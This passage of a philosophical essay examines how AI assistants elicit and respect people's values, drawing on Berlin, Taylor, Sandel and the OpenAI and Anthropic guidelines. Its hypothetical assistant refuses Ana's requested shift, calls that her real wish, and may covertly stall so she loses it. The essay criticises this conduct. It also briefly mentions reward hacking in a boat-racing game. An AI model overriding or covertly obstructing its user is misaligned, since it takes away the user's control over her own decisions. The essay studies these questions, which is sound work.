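People can also supply the wrong reasons. One of Wu's participants chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page switched the answers, the participant praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. Someone who read only the participant's reason would have recorded a concern for accuracy. Moral Graph Elicitation is less exposed to this problem than Wu's task because it asks about choices people remember from their own lives rather than a text they have just skimmed. But Ana has told the story of her father's fall many times, and her account may now be neater than what happened.

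Asking people whether a card fits is a weak check on such errors. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and a system then described their values to them. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the system's predictions agreed only moderately with the participants' own answers to one of Schwartz's questionnaires. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system misleads someone by appearing to understand them.

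Klingefjord and colleagues can fairly answer that they use satisfaction as evidence of legitimacy, and that people's acceptance of the result is part of legitimacy. They set six standards for their method: it should give detailed guidance, apply to new situations, improve as more people take part, resist manipulation, win acceptance and be open to inspection. None of these directly requires a values card to be true of the person who approved it.

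The wording of the questions matters too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they think they are teaching a machine, because they want it to learn certain norms. Moral Graph Elicitation begins by asking what ChatGPT should consider, so some values cards may describe how people want everyone else to behave.

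### Values that do not fit on a card

Suppose Ana goes to dinner because she promised her mother she would. A card could list her father's mood, his health and the chance to hear his stories, but the promise would bind her even if she noticed none of these. The woman in the transcript appealed to the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" as an order from God, but the interviewer is instructed to treat a rule as a clue to some good behind it. Taylor would probably agree with that approach, but many religious believers would not, and neither would a follower of Kant.

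Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without deciding what anyone says. But a grammar that can't express commands isn't neutral towards people who live by them. Researchers could fix this particular gap by adding a second kind of card for promises and duties. They would then have to decide how to weigh a duty against the other cards. They also could no longer assume that a wiser value replaces an older one, since Ana's promise still binds her after she finds a better reason to visit.

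### Telling articulation from suggestion

An experiment could separate what interviewers find from what they add. Researchers might recruit a few hundred people who face the same kind of decision again and again, as Ana does on Fridays, and proceed as follows:

1. Before any interview, participants write down what matters to them in that decision. They also hand over old diaries or messages, which no interviewer sees.
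2. Over several months, models from different companies and a human interviewer each question every participant, in random order.
3. In one of the interviews, the interviewer suggests a consideration borrowed from another participant's card.
4. Judges who don't know where the cards came from compare them.
5. The researchers check the cards against the old records and against what participants do over the following year.

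If Ana's cards resemble each other whoever interviews her, they probably describe her. If they look more like the other cards the same model produced, they reflect the model more than they reflect her. The borrowed consideration is a further test, because people describing themselves should reject it more often than their own considerations. The human interviewer is there because models can share a bias. All three models Rahman and colleagues tested pushed people's priorities in the same direction.

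*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) includes part of the last step. It used a role-playing game to build a profile of each participant's moral views on privacy, and a language model then used the profile to predict ten yes-or-no answers that the participant gave a few days later. But even if a card predicts conduct correctly, the interview may have caused that conduct. If an interview persuades Ana that she values her father's company, she may go to dinner more often because of it, and the card's prediction will come true. No interview can have influenced the old records, so a good card should also explain those earlier choices better than Ana's own first account did. If people start to act on the borrowed considerations, that would show that interviews can change conduct in this way.

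Conduct is also an imperfect check. A card that correctly said Ana cared about her father would have predicted her behaviour badly during the forty Fridays of overtime, because she found it hard to refuse her manager. Researchers should therefore look for occasions when little prevents a person from acting on the value described on the card, such as a Friday when the manager is on holiday and nobody has asked Ana to stay.

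## Who has the last word on what a person values?

Suppose Ana's old diaries, several interviews and what she did on Fridays when her manager was away all suggest that she values her father's company more than extra pay. One Thursday she asks her AI assistant to accept a shift for the next evening. It turns the shift down and tells her that she truly wants to have dinner with her father.

### Berlin's warning about the "real" self

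The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against this kind of reasoning in his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. A person has *negative* liberty to the extent that nobody interferes with her, and *positive* liberty when she is her own master. Berlin thought positive liberty was easier to abuse, because a person who masters herself seems to have two selves. Philosophers had called the rational, far-sighted self "real" and treated the other as a bundle of impulses. Political movements then identified the real self with a larger group, such as a nation, a church or a class. Anyone who spoke for the group could ignore what people said they wanted and force them to obey in the name of their own freedom.

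Berlin accepted that people can be blind to their own good and that coercing them is sometimes justified. He objected to the further claim that, because they have really willed it without knowing, they aren't being coerced at all. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if she were different with what she does choose.

Ana's assistant makes this further claim when it describes dinner as her own wish, which implies that she has nothing to complain about. If it had told her that it was overruling her because she would regret the shift, she could have complained about being overruled. The assistant could also overrule her less noticeably, by answering her manager so slowly that a colleague gets the shift first.

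Informed-preference theories can be abused this way because Ana-Plus is, by definition, a different person from Ana. Railton used such a figure to explain what is good for a person, but that doesn't give anyone the right to enforce it. Sandel's account can be abused too, because if an end can be part of who Rosa is, her relatives can tell her that she truly wants to obey. Thinking of her as a self without attachments would not have protected her either, since many of Berlin's targets were rationalists, who thought that anyone who reasoned properly would agree with them.

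### Being wrong does not put someone else in charge

Charles Taylor, a former student of Berlin's, replied in a 1979 essay, *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*. He argued that people can be mistaken about which of their desires matter, and that a fear or a grudge can stop someone from doing what she cares about most. Ana is therefore not the final authority on her own ends. But Taylor denied that this makes any official body the authority instead, because people differ in what fulfils them and no official doctrine could fit them all. A friend who knows Ana well may be able to advise her without having authority over her.

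This reply works better against a ministry than against an assistant that has read Ana's messages for five years and can tailor its advice to her. An argument that rests on accuracy alone will get weaker as AI improves. Suppose Ana picks the better evening 80 percent of the time, the assistant does so 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, either she is right and it is wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), so she is right in 63 percent of their disagreements. If the assistant improves to 90 percent, these probabilities become 0.08 and 0.18, and she is right in only 31 percent of their disagreements.

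However, nobody knows how to measure the 90 percent, and the company that sells the assistant has an interest in a high figure. Even if the assistant is accurate, that doesn't give it the right to decide for Ana. A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's consent. Ana is the one who will have to explain her absence to her father, and if she regrets staying away, she can learn from that. If Chang is right about commitments, on some Fridays there may be no correct answer for the assistant to predict until Ana commits herself.

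In philosophy, *paternalism* means interfering with someone's choice for her own good without her consent. John Stuart Mill opposed it for adults, but he thought it was fine to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall in the river. Changing Ana's flight because she booked the wrong date would be similar. But an assistant that can message her nearly always has time to warn her.

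### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel raises problems for each of the six things a system might follow:

- *Instructions* can be too literal. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI system trained to score highly in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
- *Intentions* can be foolish or cruel, however well the system understands them.
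- *Revealed preferences* say little about rare situations such as emergencies. They can also concern other people's lives, as when someone objects to a neighbour's sexuality.
- *Informed preferences* can still be harmful, as Hume's followers would expect.
- *Interests*, such as health, education and friendship, cause less disagreement than the others. But it may be in someone's interest to steal.
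- *Values*, which here means what a system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it, raise the problem of who supplies the definition.

Gabriel prefers the last, partly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else gives weight to instructions but limits them. People disagree about morality, so Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse, rather than the one true theory. He considers three ways to find them. Designers could start from ideas with support across cultures, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, or combine people's actual views by something like a vote.

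These procedures are meant for rules that many people have to share, and they can't show whether Ana loves her job more than her Friday dinners. But they might settle who decides. Someone behind the veil would not know whether she was Ana or Rosa, whose relatives were sure they understood her, so she would probably want each adult to have the final say about her own evenings. The public would then have the last word on the rule, and the rule would let Ana decide how to spend her Fridays.

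### What the role requires

A different approach is to ask what the system is for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They also argue that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. People already expect different things from different roles. A secretary would book Ana's shift, perhaps after mentioning a clash. A therapist might ask why she wanted it. A coach she had hired to protect her Fridays could refuse to help, and she could fire the coach.

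This avoids Berlin's problem, because a secretary can know the limits of her job without any theory of Ana's real self. It is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, which people may use as both a secretary and a confidant. The negotiation could also go badly for Ana, because her employer has a stake in how calendar assistants answer requests for overtime and may bargain for a standard under which the assistants never question a shift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for standards that people could justify to each other. Ana could reasonably object to her employer's standard, but somebody would have to make sure her objection was heard.

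### Flourishing by consent

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people live well, not just avoid harming them. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare most current alignment work to the work of twentieth-century psychologists, who learned a great deal about mental illness but could not tell from that alone what a good life is. They use *flourishing* to mean things like health, meaning, character and close relationships, in a mix that varies between people and cultures.

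They recognise the danger of paternalism. A system might contain a hidden idea of the good life, push people towards it and present this as kindness. They therefore want flourishing to be "user-authored", and distinguish *consented guidance*, in which Ana authorises a system to help her bring her daily choices into line with her larger aims, from *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else sets the aims. She could also pick a system that simply follows instructions.

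This would suit someone who knows what help she wants. But many people never change a default setting, so the company that sets the default would decide whether they got guidance. People can also change their minds after consenting. If Ana authorises the guidance in January and objects to it in March, the system has to choose which of her preferences to follow. Carroll and colleagues found this problem in all the objectives they examined.

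Rosa's case is harder. While she believed in obedience, she might have authorised a system that helped her obey. Laukkonen and colleagues say that rejecting paternalism doesn't mean satisfying every preference, appropriate or not. But if Rosa defines her own flourishing, it is unclear what would make her preference for obedience inappropriate. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many centres of oversight instead of one, including communities that adapt systems to their own needs, but Rosa's community would have agreed with her about obedience.

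### Sandel against neutrality

Sandel thinks trying to stay out of such questions is a mistake. In an interview with Gardels (2026), *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State*, he criticised a "toleration of avoidance", which means letting people live as they like without judging which ways of life are better. He thinks this neutrality is often a pretence. In *Roe v. Wade*, for example, the Supreme Court said it would take no position on the moral status of the fetus, but many people thought the rules it then set for each trimester of pregnancy implied one. He also argues that avoidance leaves a "moral void" in public life, which religious fundamentalism or extreme nationalism eventually fills.

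He prefers a "pluralism of engagement", in which citizens openly argue about the good life. His example is same-sex marriage in the United States. He thinks it succeeded because people changed their minds about what a family is, often after talking with relatives or members of their own congregation, and not because they agreed to avoid the subject.

An assistant can also be accused of pretending to be neutral. Even if it accepts every shift Ana asks for, someone decided that its Thursday reminder would mention her pay and leave out her father. That is a good reason for companies to be open about such decisions, but it doesn't entitle the assistant to decline the shift. When Gardels asked who decides what the good life is, Sandel answered that "we have to reason together as citizens about that", and suggested assemblies of people chosen by lottery. An assembly could debate whether employers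 may send requests on Friday afternoons, or what calendar assistants should do by default, but Sandel does not propose that it make personal choices for people, such as where Ana has dinner.

Sandel also contrasts a "consumerist" freedom to choose whatever one wants with a "civic" freedom to have a say in how one's society governs itself. An assistant that overrules Ana gives her neither kind of freedom. Gardels raised the view of John Gray, a philosopher in Berlin's tradition, that people will never share one idea of the good life and so need different rules in different places. Sandel was sympathetic, but said that people can't know which moral questions are non-negotiable until they have tried to persuade each other.

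### Whose practices?

A communitarian designer might have Ana's assistant follow the practices she shares with others, but she shares different practices with different people. Her family eats together on Fridays, and her colleagues cover for each other when someone is ill. Each practice gives her reasons to act, but neither includes a rule for when it should give way to the other.

Shared practices also pose a problem when some people reject them. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a society is just if it is faithful to its members' shared understandings. Susan Moller Okin objected that in a hierarchy, the people at the top have the most influence over which understandings count as shared. An assistant that had learned the customs of Rosa's community might have told her to ask her husband before she opened a bank account.

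Communitarians can allow for disagreement within a tradition. Walzer said that when a society's members disagree, it should be faithful to the disagreement and provide ways to express it. MacIntyre described a living tradition as a long argument about the goods it exists to pursue. On this view, Rosa is taking part in her tradition when she asks whether a good wife has to obey, and a designer who consulted only the tradition's elders would have misunderstood it. This version of the proposal is much better, but it no longer gives the assistant an answer to follow, because the tradition's members are still arguing.

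Will Kymlicka's distinction between two kinds of group rights is more useful here. A minority may need protection from the wider society's decisions, but liberals should not help it restrict the freedom of its own members. So Rosa's community could have an assistant that uses its language and keeps its holidays, but the assistant should not report her searches to her husband or hide from her that other women in her church manage their own money. Being free to leave would mean little if she didn't know how she could live afterwards.

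### What developers tell their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the models follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than pursue the good of humanity as the models see it. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking for an ethical justification.

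This treats a person's ends as given, much as economists do. Sandel would probably call that avoidance. OpenAI concedes part of his point by accepting that deciding what "helpful and safe" means involves value judgements.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company describing the basic aim as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Instructions are still normally the best guide to what matters to people. But they can mislead, so this wording implies that people have values which their instructions express imperfectly. It leaves open whether people chose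 those values or discovered them.

The revised Spec also contains a warning much like Berlin's. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks "paternalism or worse". The model can point out that a user might later regret an angry email, or see that a harder option "better serves their deeper commitments". But it should not treat its forecast of what she will conclude as "a decision the user has already made". The phrase "deeper commitments" suggests, as Taylor and Sandel do, that some ends matter more to a person than her present wants, but the user still decides what those ends are.

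Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email has this weakness, since nearly everyone agrees that it is wise to wait before sending one. Ana's friends, however, might disagree about whether her overtime is a lapse or an ambition.

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. It published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its model Claude. In the document, Askell and Carlsmith want users treated as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". An earlier summary in the document uses "deciding" instead of "determining". Deciding what is good for oneself sounds like choosing it, while determining it can mean finding it out. The difference is probably accidental, and either word leaves the judgement to the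 user.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude's help to show "care for their deep interests and intentions", which allows that what Ana asks for may not be what is good for her. This is closer to Railton's view, or to the fifth of Gabriel's targets, than to revealed preference. In the constitution, they ask Claude to give weight to people's long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, without ranking one above the other in every case. They also ask Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open questions in science, and they do not take good values to mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". This fits the view that people can be wrong about what is worth caring about and are still finding out, though a follower of Hume could accept the humility without accepting that view.

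This approach lets a model speak to Ana as a frank friend would. It also makes the model harder to predict, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, so she can't be sure beforehand whether it will bring up her father. Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Three requests

The answers are easiest to compare using three example requests. In the first, Ana asks for a Friday shift and nothing suggests that she will regret it. In the second, she said in January that she wanted to keep Fridays for her father, but in March she asks for the shift. In the third, she asks for the shift and has never said that she wants to keep Fridays for her father, but the assistant has inferred this from her messages.

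The second request is the hardest, because the January aim and the March request both come from Ana. She may have forgotten the aim, dropped it or decided to make an exception, and the assistant can find out by asking. Refusing her would make sense only if she had asked in January to be refused and had kept a way to cancel the arrangement. In the third case, a refusal would be based only on the assistant's guess. The table applies each view to Ana's case, which none of these writers discusses.

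| View | Clear request | Request at odds with her stated aim | Request at odds only with a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Accept the shift | Remind her, then do as she says | Accept, and never describe a refusal as her own wish |
| Following informed preferences | Accept, unless she has an important fact wrong | Do what a fully informed Ana would want | The same, so a confident guess could override her |
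| Gabriel | Accept, if fair principles allow it | Probably leave the decision to her | Probably leave the decision to her |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Accept | A scheduler reminds her and books it, but a coach may object | Accept, since a scheduler's job doesn't include guessing at her deeper wishes |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Accept | Hold her to the aim only if she authorised that | Ask whether she wants guidance of this kind |
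| Communitarian | Accept | Help her think about what she and her father owe each other | Leave the subject to people who share her life |
| OpenAI | Accept | Mention the aim and follow her answer | Raise the point if it seems useful, but don't act on the forecast |
| Askell and Carlsmith | Accept | Raise it out of concern for her long-term good, then respect her decision | Say so frankly if it seems important, then accept |
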